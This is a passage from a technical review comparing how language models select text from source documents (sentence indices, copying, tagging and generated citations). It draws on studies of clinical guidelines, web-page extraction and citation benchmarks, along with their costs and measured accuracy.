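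Copying more doesn't guarantee a better answer either. The researchers tested the models on documents written to contradict common knowledge, such as a science text with a false fact. With Llama-3-8B, the trained model gave the document's answer in 92.8% of cases, compared with 69.2% for CoCoLex, which copied more.

### What each method costs

Take a document of 200 sentences with 25 tokens each, or 5,000 tokens in total, from which the model selects 10 sentences. The calculation makes these assumptions:

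- A label such as `[137]` takes 3 tokens.
- An index in the answer takes 2 tokens, including the comma.
- Each copied sentence needs 3 extra tokens for quotation marks and a comma.
- Each tagged sentence needs 6 extra tokens for its two tags.
- An output token costs five times as much as an input token.
- The model makes no errors and doesn't reason before answering.

The last column leaves out the instructions, which would be similar for all three methods.

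| Method | Extra input | Output | Total cost, in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence indices | 200 × 3 = 600 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 5,000 + 600 + 100 = 5,700 |
| Copying, free or constrained | 0 | 10 × 28 = 280 | 5,000 + 1,400 = 6,400 |
| Tagging the full text | 0 | 5,000 + 60 = 5,060 | 5,000 + 25,300 = 30,300 |

Indexing produces one-fourteenth as much output as copying, but its total cost is only about 11% lower because most of the cost comes from reading the document. Tagging costs about five times as much as either.

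The result also depends on how many sentences the model selects. The labels add a fixed cost of 600, and each selected sentence then costs 10 with an index or 140 with copying. Indexing is therefore cheaper only if the model selects at least five sentences (600 + 10*m* < 140*m*, where *m* is the number of selected sentences). For the leaflet question, which needs two sentences, copying would be cheaper in a document of this length. Asking several questions about the same document would favour indexing more if the service charges less for input it has already processed.

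Indices have a clearer advantage in speed, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. IndexLM returns only indices partly for this reason. The relative gap narrows when the model reasons before answering. If it first writes 700 tokens of reasoning, which is within the range McCammon found, the output is 720 tokens with indices and 980 with copying.

Tagging is much less wasteful for short texts. Semin and colleagues give formulas for the length of the answer, in characters, in their own formats. For a text of *n* characters with *m* spans averaging *l* characters, tagging takes *n* + 28*m*, copying takes 13 + *m*(29 + *l*), and indexing takes 17*m*. The average grammar text has 867 characters and 14 short errors, so tagging takes about 1,260 characters, copying 480 and indexing 240. The longer answers may be worthwhile, because tagging was the most accurate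 method on that task.

### Choosing a method

Sentence indices are the better choice when whole sentences are precise enough, the document contains repeated passages, or the selection is large. They are also the simplest way to guarantee exact wording when a small model selects the text, since the small models in the clinical study often misquoted. They require a program that can reliably split the document into sentences and label them before the model reads it.

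Copying with matching works well for selecting phrases or a few sentences from a long document. It is also the practical option when the developer can't add labels, for example because users upload files directly to a commercial service. The model should copy well, and the program should display the stored text and report every copy it can't match.

Constrained copying is worth the extra work when the developer controls how the model generates text and the source contains spellings or spacing that a model tends to correct. It needs a separate way to tell identical passages apart.

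Tagging works best on short texts with many small spans to mark, such as a paragraph full of grammatical errors. It is hard to justify for a document of hundreds of sentences.

A program can also combine indexing with copying. The model gives the index of a sentence and copies the phrase it wants from it, and the program searches for the phrase only in that sentence. This allows selections smaller than a sentence and makes the program much less likely to match a repeated phrase in the wrong place. If the phrase isn't there, the program can display the whole sentence, but this may be the wrong sentence if the model's mistake was in the index.

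## Measured results on clinical guidelines and web pages

Semin and colleagues ran their tests on texts of a few hundred characters. Three other projects numbered the lines or blocks of whole documents, which is closer to how most people would use index selection. SafeLLM answers clinicians' questions with text from medical guidelines, while IndexLM and Dripper extract text from web pages. The web-page results show that selecting text by number is much faster than writing it out. The evidence that it also helps models choose better passages is weaker, and in SafeLLM's case differences between the instructions may explain much of the apparent improvement.

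### SafeLLM: four ways to answer from a guideline

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, June 2026) compared ways of answering a clinician's question with text taken from a guideline. One question was whether all patients with acute coronary syndrome should get extra oxygen. The guidelines came from a London hospital, a regional health trust and NICE, the body that issues national guidelines in England.

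| | London hospital (UCLH) | Somerset NHS Trust | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Acute care | Mostly complications of cancer and its treatment | Various conditions |
| Questions | 96 | 50 | 500 |
| Average guideline | 746 words, 73 lines | 3,153 words, 438 lines | 5,224 words, 881 lines |
| Average reference answer | 39 words | 37 words | 28 words |
| Source of reference answers | Lines selected from the guideline | Clinicians, in their own words | Guideline passages that GPT-4o-mini paired with questions, reviewed by experts |

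The units were lines of text extracted from PDF files and cleaned by hand. They averaged about ten words in the hospital guidelines and six in the NICE guidelines, so many lines must have been shorter than a sentence.

Every strategy began with the same step, in which the model chose one guideline from a list. It then used one of four strategies to find the answer:

- **LINES.** This is index selection, with each line as a unit.
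- **COPY.** The model copies out the relevant text word for word.
- **Junior.** The model first answers from memory, as a junior doctor might. A second call compares this draft with the guideline and copies out sentences that support it, correct it or add to it.
- **Safety.** The model copies out sentences and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical information.

Only LINES uses a lookup. In the other three, the model writes the text that the clinician reads.

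Ive and colleagues scored each answer by the words it shared with the reference answer, ignoring word order. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on the hospital questions. F1 is the average of the F1 scores for individual questions, so it doesn't follow exactly from the average precision and recall.

| Strategy | How much to select | Words per answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
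|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINES | As much as is relevant | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Junior | As much as is relevant | 118 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| COPY | As little as fully answers the question | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Safety | As little as answers the question | 45 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Results were similar for a second model, which the paper calls Qwen3-32B in one place and Qwen2.5-32B in another. Recall was 0.90 for LINES and 0.81 for COPY, while precision was 0.63 for LINES and 0.82 for COPY. The scores for medical terms, such as drugs and symptoms, followed the same pattern.

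### More text or better choices?

Line selection has higher recall than direct copying (COPY), but COPY has the higher F1 score in all three sets of guidelines and with every model. Ive and colleagues nonetheless conclude that line selection outperforms direct copying.

The difference in recall may have little to do with line numbers. The LINES prompt requests the "MAXIMUM number" of relevant lines and instructs the model to include a line when in doubt, whereas the COPY prompt instructs it to prefer "the minimum set of lines that fully answers the question". The paper describes LINES as selecting a minimal set of line numbers, which doesn't match the prompt it prints. Of the four strategies, the two with instructions to select as much as possible, LINES and Junior, produced answers more than twice as long as the other two, with higher recall and lower precision. Junior copies text, so the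 split follows the instructions rather than the selection method.

The prompts also differ in format. LINES lets the model write any text before its final list of numbers, while COPY allows only JSON. The tests of strict formats showed that a model can answer better when it has room to reason.

The scoring also slightly favors long answers, because extra text matches some of the reference answer's words by chance. Suppose the reference answer is sentence 2 of the medicine leaflet, "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day." A model that returns sentences 1 and 3 misses the limit, but its recall is still 25% because those sentences contain two of the eight words, "not" and "mg".

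LINES and Junior were both told to select as much as possible, so comparing them removes the biggest difference. LINES scored higher on both precision and recall on the hospital questions, with slightly shorter answers. This is the paper's best evidence for line numbers, but the comparison still doesn't isolate their effect. Junior works from a draft that may be wrong, and it has to select full sentences. The hospital's reference answers were also made of selected lines, the same units LINES chose from, which may have given it an advantage. The obvious experiment is to swap the instructions, so that COPY selects as much as possible and LINES as little as possible, but Ive and colleagues don't report one.

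There is still a case for preferring LINES in medicine, where a missing instruction usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A more general score,

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall),

treats recall as β times as important as precision. With β = 2, the average precision and recall on the hospital questions give about 0.82 for both LINES and COPY. A hospital that cares even more about recall would prefer LINES, at least with these prompts.

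### The missing measurement: altered copies

Ive and colleagues don't report how often the copied text differed from the guideline. Such errors would barely lower their word-overlap scores, because changing 10 mg to 20 mg in a 45-word answer affects only one word. They also didn't test having the model read the guideline and answer in its own words, although the paper presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting. LINES rules out invented and altered text because it looks up the text in the guideline, but the experiments can't show how many such errors this prevented.

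Other tests suggest that the share of inexact quotations could be anywhere from almost none to a majority. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 copied 94.3% of its quotations from clinical guidelines exactly. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), the same model had to quote parents' concerns from interview transcripts, and only 46.9% of its quotations appeared there word for word. Ignoring punctuation raised this to 59.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% on the same task. The test had only ten transcripts, so the precise rates mean little, but the results suggest that a model that reliably copies edited English prose may not do so with Chinese conversation.

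### What the clinicians thought

Three clinicians rated GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the 96 hospital questions. They compared each answer with the original guideline and didn't see the reference answers. They rated only LINES and Safety.

| Rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Relevant | 26.0% | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Right amount of information | 62.5% | 51.0% |
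| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The most important difference is that LINES made no major omissions, while Safety made 16. For example, when asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, Safety left out a stomach-protecting drug and the follow-up with a cardiologist, both of which LINES included. The additions LINES made were often harmless. When asked whom to contact about a patient with pancreatitis, it gave the right contacts but added sections on imaging and ongoing care.

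The raters found no major omissions in 96 answers, but the true rate may not be zero. If it were 3%, a sample of this size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The result is also odd because four LINES answers were irrelevant, and an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the clinician needed. The raters may have counted these as major additions instead.

All three raters had co-written the paper, and one had helped to write the hospital questions. They all rated the same answers for only 12 questions. All three agreed on relevance in three cases and on completeness in six, though most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Because Safety was instructed to select as little as possible, the ratings mainly compare long answers with short ones. Clinicians found fewer serious gaps in the long answers, but the ratings don't establish that line numbers were the reason.

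### Longer guidelines

On the longer guidelines, LINES gained less recall over COPY and lost more precision.

| Guidelines and model | LINES: words | LINES: precision / recall | COPY: words | COPY: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somerset, GPT-OSS-120B | 147 | 0.23 / 0.57 | 41 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 223 | 0.28 / 0.89 | 66 | 0.64 / 0.86 |
| NICE, GPT-5-mini | 441 | 0.15 / 0.94 | 69 | 0.59 / 0.89 |
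| NICE, Qwen3-235B | 225 | 0.29 / 0.85 | 46 | 0.65 / 0.83 |

Its advantage in recall was 11 points on the hospital questions but only about 2 to 5 points here, and it was statistically significant only for GPT-5-mini. That model returned 441 words on average, compared with 28 in the reference answer. A clinician in a hurry might be better off searching the guideline directly. The instruction to include anything doubtful probably does more harm in a long document because there are more doubtful lines to include.

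Every strategy scored low on the Somerset questions, partly because the clinicians had written the reference answers in their own words. An extract can contain all the right information and still share only half its words with such an answer.

Junior often had the highest recall on long guidelines, although LINES found more of the reference words with GPT-5-mini on the NICE guidelines. Ive and colleagues suggest that Junior's draft helps the model identify what to look for. On the Somerset questions, Junior had a recall of 0.64 but a precision of 0.12, with answers of 223 words.

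The researchers also removed most of the guideline before the model read it, keeping only the sections most similar to the question. On the Somerset guidelines, this raised the recall of LINES from 0.57 to 0.65, while COPY's hardly changed. This suggests that the length of the document had lowered LINES's recall.

On the NICE guidelines, the filter cut the text from over 5,000 words to about 835. LINES then found 6 to 14 percentage points more of the medical terms than COPY. However, LINES's recall of these terms fell from 0.85–0.94 without the filter to about 0.72 with it, presumably because the filter had removed some relevant text. Only the medical-term scores are usable, because the paper's table for the filtered guidelines repeats the exact answer lengths and word scores from the unfiltered ones.

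### IndexLM: the same model with and without indices

Chen and colleagues tested IndexLM on two tasks. In main-content extraction, the model keeps a page's article and drops the menus and advertisements. In query-relevant extraction, it keeps only the text that helps answer a question.

The most useful comparison is between two tests of Qwen3-4B, the model from which the researchers built the largest version of IndexLM. Without training it further, they had it write out the text in one test and return indices in the other. F1 is in per cent, and the times are averages per page.

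| Model | Output | Main content: F1 | Main content: time | Query-relevant: F1 | Query-relevant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | Text | 72.0 | 17.35 s | 26.7 | 11.04 s |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | Indices | 82.1 | – | 25.5 | – |
| IndexLM-4B | Indices | 87.4 | 0.81 s | 31.7 | 3.36 s |
| IndexLM-0.6B | Indices | 83.4 | 0.35 s | 28.6 | 1.39 s |

Having the model give passage indices instead of writing out the text raised the main-content score by ten points but slightly lowered the query-relevant score. When the untrained model wrote out the main content, its precision was 80.8% and its recall 69.9%, so it tended to leave text out. This fits the tendency of models to stop early when they copy long passages. The text relevant to a question is usually short, so it is easier to write out, and the main difficulty is deciding what is relevant.

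But the two versions didn't read the same input. The prompt for the text version contained the page's HTML, while the index version used a page that the program had already cleaned and divided into blocks. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the cleaning. A fairer test would have had the model write out text from the same cleaned blocks.

The main-content test also suits indices unusually well. Five annotators marked the article on each page as ranges of the same numbered blocks that the model would later see, so the correct answer always began and ended at a block boundary. The annotators marked 100 pages, and Chen and colleagues kept the 62 on which every pair of annotators agreed by more than 80%. This filter makes the reference answers more reliable but removes the pages where it is hardest to tell what belongs to the article.

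Training on index ranges chosen by a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, improved both scores and accounts for all of IndexLM's advantage on query-relevant extraction. Training on only one task lowered the score on the other. A version trained only on main content scored 7.9 on query-relevant extraction, compared with 25.5 for the untrained model. One trained only on query-relevant extraction scored 70.2 on main content, compared with 82.1 for the untrained model.

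Chen and colleagues also passed the extracted text to another model, which used it to answer questions from five datasets. With Qwen3-4B writing the answers, the average F1 was 51.7 when the untrained model wrote out the extracted text, 52.8 when it returned indices, and 55.4 with IndexLM-4B. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts from different pages, the answers scored higher with text written out by the untrained model (12.6) than with IndexLM-4B's selections (10.9). The results therefore don't quite support the paper's claim that IndexLM matches or beats the alternatives on every dataset.

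The gain in speed is much clearer. When extracting main content, IndexLM-4B wrote an average of 25 tokens per page, compared with 1,570 for the untrained model writing out the text, and was about 21 times as fast. It was only about three times as fast at extracting query-relevant content. There is less text to write out in that task, so indices save less, and reading the page presumably takes up a larger share of the time.

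### Dripper: a small model against rules and large models

Liu and colleagues tested Dripper, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,809 human-annotated web pages. They scored the extracted text by its overlap with the correct text in five-token sequences, which is stricter than matching single words. The table compares Dripper with two rule-based tools, Trafilatura and magic-html, and three large models.

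| Extractor | All pages | Hardest pages | Forums and other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.577 |
| magic-html | 0.714 | 0.643 | 0.469 |
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.898 | 0.861 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 | 0.902 | 0.864 | 0.943 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.910 | 0.877 | 0.950 |

Dripper came within about three points of the large models overall, though it was clearly behind on conversations. Pages too long for Dripper counted as zero. When Trafilatura handled those pages and any for which Dripper returned nothing, the score rose to 0.893.

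The large models labelled the same simplified blocks within Dripper's own system. The comparison therefore shows that a small trained model can label blocks almost as well as a large one, but it doesn't show whether labelling blocks works better than writing text.

ReaderLM-v2, the only extractor in the test that writes out the text, scored 0.228. It scored 0.689 on main content in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The two tests used different pages and scoring, and a stray symbol or missing line affects five-token sequences more than single tokens. Such a large gap is a reason not to treat either score as typical of text generation.

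Dripper was trained on 986,442 pages labelled by DeepSeek-V3.2, so it largely imitates that model at a lower cost. Training on only 2,000 of those pages was enough to beat the rules, with a score of 0.788.

Dripper's lead over Trafilatura is less certain than it looks in the table. On an older collection of test pages assembled by other researchers, Dripper scored 0.816 and Trafilatura 0.783, a lead of 3 points instead of the 24 in the table. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues wrote both the instructions for labelling the training pages and the rules for annotating their own test. Both count user comments as main content, for example, but exclude usernames and the times of posts. A general-purpose tool that defined main content differently would lose points on their test. The older collection also contains more of the news articles and blogs that many rule-based tools were designed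 for.

### Where the savings come from

Dripper processes 3.08 pages a second on one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. Liu and colleagues estimate that it needs only 4.4% of the computation of a model that reads the raw page and writes out the article. Their formula for the number of arithmetic operations is

4Ld(N² + MN + M²/2) + 24Ld²(N + M),

where N is the number of input tokens, M is the number of output tokens, and L and d describe the size of the model (28 layers and a width of 1,024). The N² term dominates for long pages, because the model compares every input token with the others.

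On average, Dripper's cleaning reduces the input from 44,590 tokens to 6,960, and the labels reduce the output from 2,345 tokens to 401. With these averages, the formula shows that cleaning the page but still writing out the article would take about 5% of the original computation, while keeping the raw page and writing only labels would take about 96%. Nearly all the saving therefore comes from the cleaning, which a system that generates text could also use.

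Models write more slowly than they read, so a shorter output saves more time than the formula for computation implies. Dripper gives up part of this advantage by writing a label for every block. Its 401 tokens are far fewer than the article's 2,345, but IndexLM needed only 25 because it could describe a whole article with a few ranges. The Dripper and IndexLM figures come from different pages, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

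*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes processing an archive of 300 billion pages. At Dripper's speed of three pages a second, one processor would need about 3,000 years to process them all. Most websites build their pages from templates, so the program groups pages with the same structure, runs the model on one page from each group, and converts the model's choices into rules that it applies to the other pages. This leaves about 1.2 billion pages for the model, or 0.4% of the total, which would take one processor about 12 years. However, a wrong choice on the sample page can affect thousands of others.

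Ma and colleagues also measured how well the extracted text preserved computer code, on a scale from 0 to 1. An early version of the system scored 0.91, and Trafilatura scored 0.13. The lookup returns the original block with its formatting, whereas rule-based tools often lose the indentation and line breaks that code depends on.

### Why choosing stays hard

Both web-page systems look for an article, which is usually one long run of blocks that looks different from the menus and advertisements. A clinician's question requires a different kind of choice, because the relevant line in a guideline may look just like the irrelevant ones around it.

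Selecting the right sentences proved difficult in the ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition, even though every system used numbered sentences. Teams received patients' questions about their hospital care, along with numbered excerpts from the patients' medical notes, and had to find the smallest set of sentences needed for an answer. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used GPT-4.1 with automatically tuned prompts and kept a sentence if at least three of five runs had selected it. On 47 test cases, its precision was 60.2% and its F1 was 63.7%. Its recall was 67.6%, meaning it missed about a third of the sentences that clinicians considered essential.

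Many of its extra sentences were reasonable. The clinicians had also marked some sentences as supplementary, and counting these as correct raised the precision to 77.8%. The top six teams were within three points of each other on the main score, but they balanced precision and recall differently. The team with the highest recall, 75.7%, had the lowest precision of the six, at 52.3%.

The third-placed system, described in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026), resembles SafeLLM's Junior. Its model drafts several answers that cite sentences from the notes, then decides which sentences those answers depend on. Arvan and colleagues argue that this is easier than judging relevance in the abstract, but their F1 of 62.9% was slightly below that of the winning system, which judged the sentences without drafting an answer first. The best single setup found 81.8%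 of the essential sentences in the 20 practice cases, but the final system, which combined seven setups by vote, found only 67.0% in the test. Twenty cases are few for tuning a system, and a hospital that tested its prompts on a similar number could easily overestimate how much its system will find.

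## Indices as citations beside a generated answer

In pure index selection, the reader sees only text from the source. This suits a clinician who wants the guideline's own wording. A patient who asks about the maximum dose may prefer a direct answer such as "two tablets a day", even though the leaflet doesn't use those words. Many systems therefore have the model write an answer in its own words and add the indices of supporting sentences as citations. The program looks up the indices as before and shows the source sentences beside the answer or behind a link.

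The lookup protects the cited text but not the answer the model writes beside it. Suppose the model writes "You can take up to 20 mg a day [2]." Index 2 exists, and the program displays its text exactly: "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day." The answer still gives twice the safe dose. A patient will notice the mistake if they read the cited sentence, but otherwise may trust the answer more because it has a citation.

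### Existence, support and reliance

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for an ideal citation, which they call faithful. The cited document must be among those the model received, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement, meaning that the model relied on it.

It is easy to check that a cited passage exists, because a program can use the same validation it uses for any list of indices. Recent models also rarely cite passages that don't exist. Arvan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 write short answers that cited numbered sentences from patients' notes. On the test cases, 177 first attempts broke a rule, nearly all by exceeding the word limit, and none had a citation error.

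A person or a second model has to judge whether a source supports a statement, because that depends on meaning. A source can support only part of a statement. For example, Claude Opus 5 quoted a guideline's aspirin dose next to a claim that gave both the dose and the week to start taking it.

Reliance is the hardest to establish. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced it from training and then found a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. Post-rationalization can also produce a plainly wrong citation, such as a document about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the word "Berlin".

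### From deterministic quoting to a built-in feature

The programmer Matt Yeung described an early form of this design in April 2024 and called it "deterministic quoting". As Willison (2025) explains in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, the model's answer comes with quotations that a program copies straight from the source, so the model cannot alter them. Willison liked the idea but thought it took sophisticated prompts and complex code to build.

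Anthropic released a built-in version for developers in January 2025. According to its current documentation, *Citations*, a developer sends one or more documents and turns citations on for all of them or none. The service splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. Developers who want different units can send their own blocks, which the service doesn't split further. For the medicine leaflet, a developer could put sentences 2 and 3 in one block, so that any citation of the dose limit would also show the exception.

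Claude returns its answer in pieces, each with a list of citations. The model writes a pointer in a standard format, and the service parses it and adds the matching text and its location. Since the model doesn't write the quotation, the developer doesn't pay for it as output. The location is a range of characters in plain text, pages in a PDF, or blocks in a document the developer has divided. Characters and blocks are numbered from 0 and pages from 1, and the end of each range is one past the last item, so "5 to 6" in a PDF means page 5 alone. If the developer overlooks these rules, the program will highlight the wrong place beside a correct quotation.

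Claude can use some material that it can't cite. This includes the title and context note that a developer can add to each document, so a publication date placed in a leaflet's note could appear in an answer without a citation. It also includes scanned PDFs that contain only images.

Citations may also be missing when a developer expects them. In Anthropic's example, Claude extracts two colours from the text "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Each colour comes back with the sentence it came from, but Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has both a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither. Missing citations are a particular risk when the developer asks for only JSON, because the request succeeds but the response may have few citations or none. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "grass_color: green", and converting the lines to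 structured data afterwards. Pure index selection doesn't have this problem, because the indices are the answer and can be written in JSON as numbers.

Even a well-formed citation may not show everything the reader needs. When Willison tried the feature on text from his review of 2024, Claude wrote that 18 organizations had broken the "GPT-4 barrier" with 70 models. The cited passage contained both numbers, but it began "I'm relieved that this has changed completely", and Claude hadn't cited the earlier sentence that showed what "this" referred to.

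The performance claims made at launch come from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported that in its internal evaluations the feature outperformed most developers' own systems, raising "recall accuracy" by up to 15%. Tarun Amasa, the head of Endex, which makes software for financial firms, said that the feature had cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0% and raised the number of references per response by 20%. The drop to 0% combines two kinds of error, and a service that parses every pointer should remove most formatting problems by design. It also doesn't measure how often the cited passages supported Endex's answers. Jake Heller of Thomson Reuters made a more modest claim, that the feature was much easier to maintain than the one his team had built.

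### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers who build their own citation systems, compares three sizes of citable unit. Citing a whole document is imprecise, and citing a range of lines shows the exact evidence but is harder for the model. The guide recommends a block, such as a contract paragraph, as the default. Each unit should keep the same label across runs and make sense to a human reader.

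OpenAI's recommended citation has an opening marker, the word "cite", a source label such as `turn0file1`, an optional line range such as `L8-L13`, and a closing marker. OpenAI advises developers to keep to this format because its models were trained on a very similar one. It warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more errors, especially when the model does little reasoning or uses most of its reasoning on a difficult question. In general, the model should write only the source label, and the program should work out which lines to highlight. The suggested prompt also includes instructions never to invent labels and to cite both sides when sources disagree.

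A prompt can't enforce any of this, so the guide includes a program that extracts the citations from the answer. The program checks that each label has the right form, but it doesn't compare the labels with a list of real sources. If the model wrote `turn0file99` and there were only three files, the citation would pass. The program also skips malformed citations, and its cleaning function removes only the citations it has recognised, so malformed ones would stay in the displayed text. Developers who copy this code should add a check against the stored labels and a warning when a citation fails.

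### Scoring support: LongCite

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested sentence-level citations on 1,000 questions about long English and Chinese documents. They numbered every sentence and had each model answer and cite in a single pass.

Their measures of support adapt precision and recall to generated answers. For citation recall, each statement scores 1 if its cited sentences together fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. A statement without a citation scores 1 if it needs none, as with "In summary", and 0 otherwise. For citation precision, each citation scores 1 if it supports at least part of its statement and 0 if it is irrelevant. The answer's recall and precision are the averages of these scores, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

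Suppose a model tells the patient, "You can take up to 10 mg a day [2]. This limit doesn't apply under specialist care [3, 6]. Avoid alcohol [4]." The cited sentences fully support the first two statements but not the third, so recall is 2/3. Of the four citations, 2 and 3 are relevant, while 6 (storage) and 4 (dizziness) are not, so precision is 1/2. F1 is about 0.57.

These scores compare the citations with what the model wrote, whereas the earlier versions of precision and recall compare the selection with a list of right answers. A model that replied "Store the tablets below 25°C [6]" to the question about the maximum dose would get full marks for citation precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the correctness of the answers separately.

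| Model | Citation F1 | Average cited passage (tokens) | Correctness without citations | Correctness with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.4 | 174 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 100 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 | 67.6 | 71.7 |

The ordinary models gave worse answers when they also had to cite, though Claude 3 Sonnet's were only slightly worse. GPT-4o cited about six sentences at a time. LongCite-8B, which the researchers trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had the best citation score and cited much shorter passages, and its answers were more accurate with citations than without.

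LongCite-8B was trained to cite as it writes, using 44,600 examples in which the citations were added after the answer. A larger model first wrote a question and an answer about a document. The program then used the answer to search the document for relevant chunks, and the model added citations to those chunks and narrowed each citation to particular sentences. These examples can teach a model to find good support, but they don't record which sentences the answer came from.

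The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT-4o judged the citations, including its own. *CiteEval* (2025) later found that the LongCite models often omitted citations, and that longer responses in general were more likely to lack them (a correlation of 0.68). It suggested that the LongCite measure overrates long answers because every statement that needs no citation gets full marks.

These results are two years old, and the models are older. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of unit size used the benchmark's 585 English questions with four open models and a different judge. The models still had difficulty citing single sentences. Even when Llama-3.3-70B cited only two or three sentences for a statement, its F1 was 0.51. In one example, the model correctly described one of Alberic III's family relationships but cited only the sentence that named him, not the ones that gave the relationship.

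The larger units that improved the citations hardly affected the answers. Moving to the best unit size for citations changed overall correctness by −2.3% to +4.4%, depending on the model. Unit size can also reverse the ranking of models. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.54 with two-sentence units, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B at 0.40 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.39. With four-sentence units, both larger models scored higher than it did. A developer comparing models on a published benchmark should therefore check that it uses units of about the same size as their own.

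### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can also add the citations in a separate step after the model finishes its answer. In September 2025, Saxena, Padia and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, using Llama-3.1-8B for nearly every method. Their four datasets were ALCE (questions on short passages), the LongCite benchmark, REASONS (scientific sentences that need a reference) and FEVER (claims to verify).

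The table shows two pairs of methods. The "retrieval" methods search for relevant text before citing. Of the "advanced" methods, the one that cites during writing uses step-by-step reasoning, and the other searches repeatedly for evidence to attach and verify. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is citation correctness, the F1 score against a list of reference citations, and the second is coverage, the share of those reference citations that appear in the response.

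| Dataset | Retrieval, while writing | Retrieval, afterwards | Advanced, while writing | Advanced, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 / 34.0 | 34.0 / 62.0 | 20.5 / 37.2 | 42.2 / 74.8 |
| LongCite benchmark | 16.7 / 57.7 | 9.3 / 78.0 | 12.1 / 65.2 | 11.5 / 78.2 |
| REASONS | 28.2 / 80.2 | 27.2 / 81.4 | 27.2 / 97.0 | 25.9 / 98.9 |
| FEVER | 76.9 / 70.2 | 67.1 / 75.4 | 93.7 / 27.2 | 76.6 / 74.4 |

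Citing after writing had higher coverage than citing while writing in all eight comparisons, but higher correctness only on ALCE. On FEVER, the advanced method for citing while writing was very accurate but found only about a quarter of the reference citations. Two librarians checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. The cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses cited afterwards and 69% of those cited while writing, and fabricated or wrong sources appeared in 37% and 41%, respectively. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

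There are reasons to doubt the numbers. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet the advanced method of citing afterwards has a coverage of 74.8% on ALCE and a recall of 31.8%. The paper also names retrieval as the main source of improvement on every dataset, but on ALCE, adding retrieval to the simplest method of citing afterwards, a plain prompt, lowered correctness from 88.1% to 34.0%. The scoring must differ somehow between those two tests. The gain in coverage is consistent enough to take seriously, at least for small models, but the recommendation for high-stakes uses needs better evidence.

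### ArchEHR-QA: citing patients' notes

The ArchEHR-QA competitions test citations against lists that clinicians drew up. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which 29 teams took part. Systems had to answer questions using numbered excerpts from patients' notes and cite the sentences that supported each answer. The excerpts averaged 26 sentences in the test set. The strict score counted only the sentences that annotators had marked as essential.

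One patient asked whether medicine could have cleared the sludge in his bile duct without an ERCP, a procedure in which doctors reach the duct with an endoscope. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 of the notes were essential. A sample system answer cited 1, 3, 7 and 8, so its strict precision and recall were both 1/2. It said that medication alone might not clear the blockage and cited sentence 1, which describes the procedure and the blockage but doesn't mention medication. It also said that the antibiotic had not been enough to flush out the sludge and cited sentence 3, which only recommends that the patient stay on it.

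The competition's evidence score would still give the system credit for citing sentence 1, because it compares the cited numbers with the annotators' list and doesn't measure whether each sentence supports the statement beside it. (Separate measures compared the wording of the answers with reference texts.) A high score for finding essential sentences is therefore only indirect evidence that the answer is well supported.

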